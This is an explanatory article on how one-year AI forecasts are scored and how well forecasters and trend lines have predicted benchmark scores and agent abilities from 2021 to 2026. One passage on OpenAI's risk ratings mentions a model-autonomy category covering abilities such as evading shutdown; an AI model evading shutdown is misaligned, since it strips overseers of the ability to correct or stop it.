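# One-year forecasts of AI agents and automation: their track record and their limits

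## What is a one-year AI forecast, and how is it scored?

A one-year AI forecast is a dated, checkable prediction about artificial intelligence that comes due roughly six to eighteen months after someone makes it. Researchers, company executives, professional forecasters and hobbyists publish them on forecasting platforms, in surveys and on social media. The predictions cover test scores, company revenue, the share of firms that use AI, and jobs lost. Unlike predictions about 2040, they come due soon enough for readers to compare a forecaster's old predictions with what happened before trusting the new ones.

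Several terms recur in these forecasts. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 software problems from real projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a system's score is the percentage it solves. A benchmark is saturated when top scores are near the maximum, which makes it much less useful for comparing the best systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Its time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. So a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only five minutes.

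Other forecasts are about how AI spreads. Diffusion is the gradual adoption of an existing technology by people and firms, as when a law firm starts using a model that has been on sale for two years. Proliferation is the broader spread of AI capability to more users, firms, tasks and developers, including through cheaper and openly released models. Giving away a model that matches last year's most expensive one counts as proliferation even before any firm adopts it.

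An architectural change is a change to the model's own design, such as replacing the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models. More computing power, new training methods and better tools around the same model do not count.

### What makes a forecast checkable

"Agents will arrive next year" is hard to prove wrong, because the forecaster can decide afterwards what counts as an agent and what counts as arriving. In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection that grades old predictions, marked this "mostly false" and added that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to evaluate. A forecast of a benchmark score is easier to check. The same collection includes a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions,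 by the end of 2025. The highest score it reports is 37.2%, about 38 percentage points below the forecast.

To make a forecast checkable, its author has to fix a date, a quantity or event, a source for the outcome, and a rule for the awkward cases. The outcome by which people then judge the forecast, under rules written in advance, is its resolution. (Weather forecasters use "resolution" for something else, the ability to sort occasions into groups that turn out differently.)

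*Question writing and submission guidelines*, published by the forecasting platform Metaculus, suggests a test credited to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A clairvoyant should be able to say definitively whether the question's criteria came true. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does poorly on this test because nobody has settled how to tell one AI goal from another. The guidelines suggest replacing the big question with several narrow ones.

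AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, whose questions also ran on other platforms, has well-posed examples. In Metaculus' version, one question was what OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues would total by December 31, 2025, in billions of US dollars. Annualized revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company it can be far above the year's actual revenue, so omitting the word "annualized" would change the right answer a great deal. The survey's rules for SWE-bench Verified were similarly strict. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) explains that the rules counted only a system's first attempt at each problem, which excluded a 71.7% result for OpenAI's o3 model that came from the best of five attempts.

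A forecast may be hard to score even if it specifies a date and a price. In 2016 two members of the effective altruism community bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made primarily of a cultured animal product for under $100. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* reports that as the date approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the bettors needed an arbiter.

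### Scoring a probability

A forecast is about either an event or a number. For an event, the forecaster states the probability that it will happen. For a number, such as a benchmark score, the forecaster ideally states a distribution, which shows how likely each range of values is.

The usual measure for yes/no forecasts is the Brier score,

$$(p - o)^2,$$

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Someone who gives 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Over many questions, one takes the average.

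| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

The squaring matters because it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but announces *p*. By their own lights, the score to expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

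The forecaster's announcement doesn't affect the last term. The first term has a minimum of zero, when *p* equals *q*. If the forecaster actually believes the probability is 70%, announcing 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, announcing 50% gives 0.25, and announcing 100% gives 0.30.

Brier (1950) proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* to grade weather forecasters without tempting them to game the system. He warned that anyone who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify it "is fooling nobody but himself". His version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure. Scores from different publications are directly comparable only if they use the same version.

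Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which they gave 70% come true. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about individual questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 1,499 questions, mostly on current affairs, of which about 29% resolved "yes". Someone who answered 29% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated on that set. They would have had a Brier score of about 0.21 (0.29 × 0.71), where lower is better. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which gave different probabilities to different questions, scored 0.134.

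### Scoring a number

When a forecast is a probability distribution, we can look at the outcome's percentile, which is the share of the forecaster's probability that lay below the actual value. A high percentile means the forecaster underestimated the quantity, and a low one means they overestimated it.

A small prediction market on the top RE-Bench score of 2025 provides a real example of a forecast distribution. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning engineering problems on which 1.0 corresponds to an expert's reference solution. In one snapshot, traders put 19% on a score below 1.0, 19% on 1.0 to 1.2, 28% on 1.2 to 1.4, and the rest on higher scores. The research organization Epoch AI gives the outcome as 1.13, about two thirds of the way through the second range, which puts it near the 31st percentile of the forecast (19 plus roughly 12). The traders expected somewhat more progress than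 occurred, but the result was well within the range they considered plausible. A score of 1.7 would have been above the 85th percentile, and the traders would have expected too little progress.

One percentile proves little, since an outcome should land above the 90th percentile one time in ten. Over many questions, a good forecaster's percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100. If they bunch near the top, the forecaster keeps underestimating. If they bunch at both ends, the forecaster is overconfident, because the distributions are too narrow. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% confidence intervals on questions about 2027 and 2030, and concluded from the answers, before any outcomes were known, that most of them were probably overconfident.

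Published forecasts often give only a median. One person's median is the value they think is equally likely to be too high or too low, and a group's is usually the middle of its members' best guesses. Comparing a median with the outcome shows the direction and size of the miss, but not whether the forecasters had allowed for a miss that large. A 20-point miss is much more forgivable in someone who said "60%, give or take 25" than in someone who said "60%, give or take 5".

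### Two baselines to beat

A small error might only mean that the question was easy. Meteorologists account for this by measuring skill, which the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research defines as accuracy relative to a reference forecast that takes no expertise. Two reference forecasts are useful for AI.

The simpler baseline is "no change", which predicts that next year's value will equal today's. It is mostly a weak baseline for AI benchmark scores, which change quickly, but it does better on slow-moving social quantities. For example, AI Digest also asked its respondents to forecast the percentage of Americans who would name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem. According to Epoch AI, the figure started at around 0.4%, the median forecast was 2%, and the outcome was about 0.625%. "No change" missed by roughly 0.2 percentage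 points, while the median forecast missed by about 1.4.

Trend extrapolation, which assumes the past rate of change will continue, is the harder baseline to beat when a quantity is growing. If the quantity tripled last year, the forecast is that it will triple again. A forecaster who claims insight into AI progress ought to beat this baseline, or at least know when the trend will break. Extrapolation still requires judgment. Someone has to choose the starting point and decide whether to assume growth by a constant amount or a constant multiple each year, and a percentage score cannot rise past 100. Epoch AI found that respondents who extrapolated RE-Bench scores arrived at different forecasts, and it was not always clear what data they had used.

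Both baselines also depend on today's value, which forecasters may not know. The AI Digest survey listed 35% for respondents as the best score on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%.

For yes/no questions, the equivalent baseline is the rate at which similar events usually happen. It matters most for rare events. If something happens in 2% of cases, a forecaster who always says 0% gets an average Brier score of 0.02, which looks excellent but takes no skill.

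### Why one year's results are weak evidence

Luck plays a large part in these scores. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, by a Metaculus employee, simulated a forecaster who knew the true probability of every event and rivals who stated that probability with random noise added. The scoring rule was a relative of the Brier score that also rewards honesty. In a tournament of 50 questions, a rival whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect forecaster about 24% of the time, and the noisiest rival won about 8% of the time. With 100 questions, a standard statistical test would detect even a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that it takes 1,000 or more hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one.

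AI forecasting has far fewer. AI Digest's 2025 survey had eleven questions. Open Philanthropy (2023), a large funder of AI safety work, reviewed 111 questions on AI progress that it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. Their horizons ranged from six months to more than six years, so even fewer were one-year forecasts.

The simulation also assumed that the questions were independent, but AI questions are not. One strong model release can raise scores in coding, mathematics and computer use in the same week. Epoch AI notes that results on the survey's five benchmarks correlate with one another, perhaps because they all reflect a single underlying capability. If so, a forecaster who guessed right about that capability would look right on all five benchmarks. Adding respondents does not help much, because a thousand forecasts of the same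 number are still scored against only one outcome.

Track records also depend on which predictions people remember. *2025 in AI predictions* found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, but pointed out that people who make notable near-term predictions tend to expect impressive things. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews collects successful predictions and is impressed. I doubt that either list shows how good forecasters are in general, because their compilers chose entries after the fact or from predictions that had attracted attention.

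Registering forecasts in advance stops people from leaving out the ones they got wrong. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says its authors did this for a second year because they had found the first round useful. Registration does not make the participants typical, though, because they chose to take the survey.

The thing being forecast can also change or become impossible to measure before the date arrives. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled, and they lost one of their own questions because a US government shutdown had halted data collection. Benchmarks can change too. Epoch AI reports that a July 2025 update changed most of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, and that about 10% of the tasks rely on live web data, so a score from December does not measure quite the same thing as one from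 January. Question writers can avoid this problem by specifying a fixed set of tasks, as Binksmith and colleagues did when they tied their Cybench question to the 40 tasks published in August 2024.

One survey question was whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, a system with a "High" rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework behind the rating. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that the question would therefore resolve as ambiguous, but Epoch AI's later analysis lists it as a "yes". The median forecast was 30%, which gets a Brier score of 0.49 if the question resolved as "yes" and can't be scored if it resolved as ambiguous.

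## How well have forecasters predicted benchmark scores?

Forecasters predicted benchmark scores badly in 2021, but by 2025 at least those who followed AI closely were predicting them much better. The improvement is less clear among established experts, whose median forecast on a coding benchmark at the end of 2025 was still much too low. Most of the evidence comes from four exercises in which people recorded numerical forecasts.

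### The miss of 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who works on machine learning, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The pay was modest, about $20 per person per question.

MATH, the benchmark that forecasters found hardest to predict, has about 12,000 problems from middle-school and high-school math competitions. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Of the other two benchmarks, one measured how well models recognize actions in videos, and the other measured how well they classify images altered to fool them. The first forecasts came due after nine to eleven months.

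| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both lay outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. On altered images, the forecasters had expected too much.

Dividing the forecast gain by the actual gain makes it easier to compare misses across benchmarks. The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to rise by 5.8 points, but it rose by 43.4, so they forecast 13% of the actual gain. They did not expect a score above 50% until June 2025.

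The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, started from PaLM, Google's general language model, which scored 8.8% on MATH. They trained it further on web pages and scientific preprints full of mathematics, keeping the formulas that the usual clean-up of web text often destroys. That raised the score to 33.6%. They then had the model write 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer, which raised the score to 50.3%. Voting helps because there are usually many more ways to get a problem wrong than to get it right.

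The forecast of 12.7% was plausible for a general-purpose model, since OpenAI's latest public model scored 19.1% in the same tests. The forecasters mainly failed to allow for a strong team working specifically on mathematics, with methods that hardly existed yet. Lewkowycz and colleagues cite one paper for voting and one for chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its steps), both from 2022, after the contest had closed.

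Luck also played a part, because Google released the Minerva result on June 30, 2022, the day the question resolved. If Google had released it a day later, the best published score would apparently still have been 6.9%, and the 12.7% forecast would have been too high. But Minerva's score would still have exceeded the forecast for June 2023, which was 21%.

The Hypermind forecasters may have been careless, since $20 was little incentive to think hard, and the software limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Steinhardt had a partial check on both explanations. He had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 for a forecast of the MATH score in 2026, with no limit on its width. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Steinhardt himself had been surprised by how optimistic the Hypermind forecasts were. He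 suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse, but none had registered predictions that could settle the question.

### A second attempt, with reasons

Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, then published his own forecasts for June 30, 2023, after a one-hour exercise with his research group. The group approached MATH from several directions:

- They listed improvements that someone could make to Minerva fairly easily. A better way of choosing among sampled answers might add 8 points, more training on mathematics about 5, a better-trained base model about 4, and better chain-of-thought prompting 3 to 5. If a large company tried, they thought the median gain would be 21 points, for a score of 71%.
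- They extrapolated the trend. A straight line gave 85%, but scores on other benchmarks had usually risen more slowly after a big jump. At 60% of the earlier pace, the answer was again 71%.
- They looked at how often companies published relevant models, and estimated a 12% chance of no significant progress at all.

Steinhardt's median forecast was 73%, after he adjusted it slightly towards the Metaculus community's 74%. He gave a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of a score above 90%. For MMLU, where progress had been steadier, his median was 82%.

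The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. He had forecast 118% of the actual gain on MATH and 77% on MMLU. Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did worse, with medians at the time of his post of 64.1% on MATH and 72.5% on MMLU. The MMLU result fell far outside their distribution for the second year in a row, even though their forecasts closed a month after his.

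Steinhardt went back over his list of expected causes of progress to check whether his forecast had been right for the right reasons. The new MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI researchers had trained further on mathematics. He guessed that about 8 points of the gain came from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, 5 from its larger size, 4 from a better balance between size and training data, and 2 from more data overall. He subtracted a point because the model had seen less specialized mathematics than Minerva. Most of these causes were on his list in some form, but he had forgotten that new models would train on more general data and that a new record-setting model could be worse than the previous one in some respect.

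The improvement Steinhardt had thought most promising, a better way of choosing among answers, did arrive. It added about 10 points, but its developers had used training data that the question's rules excluded. Under looser rules the result would have been close to 80%, still within his forecast range. His forecasts did well, but they covered only two questions, and he was also the judge in case of ambiguity, which he called "a bit sketchy".

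### Experts against superforecasters

Steinhardt's forecasts raised the question of whether AI experts predict AI better than skilled general forecasters do. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, allows a comparison. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and experts in fields such as AI, climate change and pandemics. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it rewarded participants both for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

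The AI forecasts were for 2024 or later, so they are two- to three-year forecasts and harder than the one-year kind. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the outcomes on three language benchmarks (QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages):

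| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups predicted scores that were too low, and the superforecasters were further off on all three benchmarks. The gap was similar on a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Scores on language benchmarks tend to rise together, so the three benchmark misses are not fully independent.

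The superforecasters may have done poorly partly because they knew less about recent results. In the tournament's first stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had just scored 50.3%. They may not have had time to take that result into account, and their forecasts were much higher by the final stage. The experts had apparently heard of Minerva sooner.

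Over all the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters had nearly identical accuracy, so I would not conclude that experts are better forecasters in general. On climate technology, the experts' optimism made their forecasts less accurate. They expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to be captured directly from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the outcome was 0.01 million. The climate experts and AI experts are different people, but experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, and AI may have happened to be a field where this made their forecasts more accurate.

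Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the mix of questions, many of which were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. For MATH, however, "no change" would have been a terrible forecast. The median of the group's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that the medians beat "no change" and none that they beat the trend.

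### Forecasts for the end of 2025

AI Digest's survey is the best test so far of one-year benchmark forecasts, because 421 people answered the same questions under detailed rules. It was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. AI Digest recruited respondents mostly through its newsletter and its posts on X, so they were far from representative of the public, or even of AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

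Five of the questions were about benchmarks. FrontierMath, the last in the table, consists of original mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days to solve.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain as a share of actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
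| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

This is a big improvement on 13% for MATH in 2021. The respondents expected large gains on all five benchmarks and large gains occurred, though a few of the numbers need a closer look.

The FrontierMath forecast was not as good as it seems. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24% on FrontierMath. By the end of 2024, this score had already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast of people who answered before the announcement, according to Binksmith and colleagues. The overall median was 40% because many people answered later. The AI Futures Project counts 275 of the 413 entrants on the survey's leaderboard as having forecast after the announcement.

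Epoch AI described the median OSWorld forecast as fairly close when it believed the result was 66.3%. It later corrected the result to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error to 12.6 points. The RE-Bench result may also be too low. It comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, either of which might have scored higher. Some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest average that the benchmark's designers thought possible.

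Forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. Epoch AI guesses at two causes, based on explanations from a few dozen respondents. Some respondents focused on how hard the tasks were and didn't extrapolate from past scores. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores because these would attract scrutiny. Anthropic did publish the top result, in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks.

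The starting score probably also contributed to the error. As the previous section explained, respondents saw a best score of 35% when the true figure was at least 45%. If they had added the same 27 points to 45%, their median would have been 72%, and the miss would have been half as large. They might not have reasoned this way, but the calculation suggests that part of the error came from the wrong starting score rather than from misjudging future progress.

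The median forecast was clearly too high on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Respondents argued that AI companies were competing on it, that coding suits models trained to reason, and that scores often rise quickly to saturation once they start improving. Epoch AI thought these arguments were sound and was puzzled that scores had stopped near 81%. Faulty test problems keep the achievable score below 100%, which may explain part of the error.

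### OpenAI's risk ratings

The survey also included four questions on whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. These ratings depend on both what the models can do and how the company interprets its own rules, so they are harder to forecast than a test score.

The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from "Low" to "Medium" and a 65% chance of the same rise for model autonomy, which covers abilities such as evading shutdown and self-improvement. Both ratings rose within months. Binksmith and colleagues attribute the cybersecurity increase to OpenAI's Deep Research system and the autonomy increase to its o3-mini model. A question on persuasion, which had a median of 40%, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

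Whether forecasters did well or badly on this part of the survey depends on a judgment call about the disputed question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, for which the median forecast was 30%. If that question counts as a "yes", the median forecasts' average Brier score on the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. If it counts as ambiguous, the average on the other two is 0.14.

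Epoch AI treats it as a real forecasting error and has a plausible explanation. A model could meet OpenAI's criteria for "High" either by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents argued, apparently correctly, that models would not come up with truly novel threats. But they gave too little weight to help for novices, which is the criterion that Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met.

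### A forecast for 2026 that failed early

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute now runs with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people in the AI industry. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer. The survey should eventually have put many questions to the same people over several years, which the earlier exercises did not do.

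One of the panel's forecasts has already proved too low. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher, and concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

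GPT-5.2 solved five of the test's 15 problems, and the small number of problems makes its score less impressive. A reader commented under the institute's post that the previous best models had solved one problem each and three in total, so GPT-5.2 had only raised the number solved by at least one model from three to five.

With only 15 problems, luck matters a lot. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. The question also counts only the best score by any model. If ten models of that strength took the test independently, the chance that at least one would solve five or more would be nearly 40%. This weakens the result as evidence about AI's programming ability. It doesn't do much to excuse the forecast's error, though, because panelists were predicting the best score and should have allowed for lucky runs on such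 a short test.

The panel may also have underestimated AI progress on another question. In a survey wave published in February 2026, the institute asked when AI would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting ability. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and its article disputes claims that AI has caught up.) The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* later reported that several systems had probably matched superforecasters. One of them ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. It would be unfair to call the forecast a miss yet, because the question was about outperforming superforecasters, not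 matching them, and "by 2028" includes earlier dates.

### Who came closest?

Steinhardt ranked forecasts made in 2022 for the following two years. He put Metaculus's and his own first, followed by those of the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters, and finally Hypermind. Part of this ranking was provisional because the tournament had no question about 2023, so he judged its forecasts for 2024 against Metaculus's forecasts from a year later. The actual outcomes have since confirmed that the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters.

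*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, interprets this history as showing that machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved while superforecasters kept underestimating scores. It recommends regular tournaments on questions six to 24 months ahead, with separate track records for each type of forecaster. That seems right to me, but the evidence that researchers improved is thin. It consists largely of two forecasts by one professor and those of the tournament's experts, who had not made forecasts in 2021. The review also counts Hypermind's entrants as superforecasters, although they were people who had joined a contest for small prizes.

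Steinhardt suggested that effort might explain some of the change. The pessimism he had noticed among researchers in 2021 came from informal conversations, whereas in 2022 the experts wrote down numbers and had some incentive to get them right. If he is right, a researcher's offhand remark about next year is much less reliable than their considered forecast.

In AI Digest's survey, specialists in AI forecasting did well. Ajeya Cotra, who researches the subject, came third. Her review on Planned Obsolescence shows that she overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast about a week before the o3 announcement. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did particularly well on Cybench, where most people were too low, and worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they were too high. These ranks cover only the staff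 who chose to share their names. A colleague of theirs chose the scoring method and decided the resolutions, and he kept his own rank anonymous for that reason.

Forecasters' long-run views had little relation to their accuracy over one year. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast faster benchmark progress than the others, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in how well the two groups did. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about existential risk.

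It is unclear whether crowds on forecasting platforms still have the advantage they had in 2023. In early 2025 Metaculus hosted the survey's questions, but only three or four people had answered each one. Their forecasts were closer than the survey median on SWE-bench Verified (77.3%), further off on OSWorld (52.3%) and equally far off on Cybench (62.3%).

### Has the underestimation gone?

People who follow AI closely underestimate benchmark scores much less than they used to, but they probably still underestimate them. Four of the five median forecasts in AI Digest's survey were below the result, two of them only slightly. Most of the known problems with the results also suggest that forecasts were too low. The OSWorld correction made the forecast look lower, testing the strongest models on RE-Bench could only have raised that score, and the early FrontierMath forecasts proved too low within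 weeks.

There is less reason to think that much has changed for wider groups of experts. If the reader's count of one solved problem is right, the panel's median expert predicted about 27% of the rise on LiveCodeBench Pro that followed almost immediately. But that is one small benchmark, and the AI Digest respondents, who never forecast it, might have done just as badly.

Adding a fixed amount to every forecast to correct for all this would be a mistake. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had been rising quickly, and the people who expected the fastest progress were the most wrong. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. The best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which called progress on the benchmark "surprisingly slow".

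## How well do trend lines predict what agents can do?

Trend lines correctly predicted large gains in 2025 and 2026, but most were too low. Much of the error came from which years of past data forecasters chose to extend. Two published methods express the extrapolation as an equation, so anyone can repeat the calculation and look for where it went wrong. One predicts benchmark scores from model release dates, and the other predicts the length of task an agent can finish.

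### From release date to benchmark score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of forecasting the best score any model would reach on a benchmark. In February 2025 they used one of the six to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks for January 2026.

That version has two steps. First they fitted a straight line to the general ability of leading models over time:

$$z = cx + d,$$

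where *x* is a model's release date and *z* is its ability score. The ability score was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and pick the better one. Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn many such wins and losses into one number per model. Only models on the frontier counted for this line, meaning those that no earlier model had already beaten.

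The second step turns the ability score into a benchmark score *y* between 0 and 1:

$$y = \sigma(az + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. As *u* goes from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3, the benchmark score goes from 50% to 73% to 88% to 95%, so equal steps in ability add 23 points, then 15, then 7. A steady rise in ability can therefore look like a burst of progress on one benchmark and stagnation on another. RE-Bench scores can exceed 1, so Pimpale and colleagues made the curve for that benchmark level off at 1.67.

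The other five versions change one or both steps. Some use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, instead of the release date. Some replace Elo with PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures how models differ. Some skip the ability score and fit a sigmoid directly from date or compute to the benchmark score.

Pimpale and colleagues compared the versions in a backtest, fitting each one to older models and checking its predictions for newer ones. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, then used the first group to predict the second, the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models across six benchmarks. An error of 0.10 is about 10 percentage points.

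| Starting from | Error with no ability score | Error with Elo | Error with PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |

Release date with PC-1 did best, and release date with Elo came second. Pimpale and colleagues chose the Elo version because almost every leading model has a public Elo rating, while PC-1 requires running each model on many benchmarks. Most companies had also stopped disclosing their training compute.

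The backtest is weaker evidence about one-year forecasts than it appears from the table. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, while the real forecast covered eleven. The six benchmarks also tested skills like answering exam questions and following instructions, not agent tasks. The expected error for the real forecast should therefore probably have been at least 9.5 points.

### The forecasts for January 2026

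An agent's score depends on the model and on the setup around it. Elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model through better tools, better instructions and repeated attempts, can matter as much as a new model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in a simple setup that Pimpale and colleagues built with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. The same model solved 62.2% in the best public setup.

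They therefore made two forecasts. The low-elicitation forecast used 17 models in the same simple setup, and estimates how well an agent would do if nobody tuned it for the test. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. RE-Bench had no public leaderboard results, so they made only a low-elicitation forecast for it, using scores from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

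| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

On the first two benchmarks, the equation's forecasts were almost the same as the median forecasts from AI Digest's respondents, 88% and 62%, and slightly more accurate on both. On RE-Bench, the respondents' median of 1.1 was far closer to the actual result of 1.13 than the equation's 0.73. That comparison is unfair to the equation, because its forecast was for untuned agents and 1.13 was the best score anyone reported.

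Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low. Nearly all their data came from models that improved mainly through more and better initial training. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 introduced another way to improve models, which was to use much more computation for reasoning before answering. The forecasting method did not account for growth in this inference compute.

This could explain the misses on Cybench and RE-Bench, but it can't be the whole explanation. All three forecasts use the same Elo line, and a sigmoid always rises with ability, so if the only error had been that the line was too flat, all three forecasts would have been too low. But the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high, so something in the second step must have pushed it up. One possible cause is that the curve has a ceiling of 100%, which agents can't reach because some of the benchmark's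 problems are faulty. Another is that the leaderboard results came from agents with different tools, so some of the apparent gain from better models may have come from better tools.

The method can also forecast when agents will reach a given score. For a RE-Bench score of 1.0, which matches the expert baseline, the best guess was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents passed 1.0 by the end of 2025, a year ahead of the best guess. That was inside the interval, but this is a weak test of the method because the interval spans nearly eight years.

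### A trend in task length

Benchmark percentages stop at 100, which is why the first method needs a sigmoid. Time horizons have no such ceiling. METR introduced them in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page it updates as it tests new models, explains how it calculates them:

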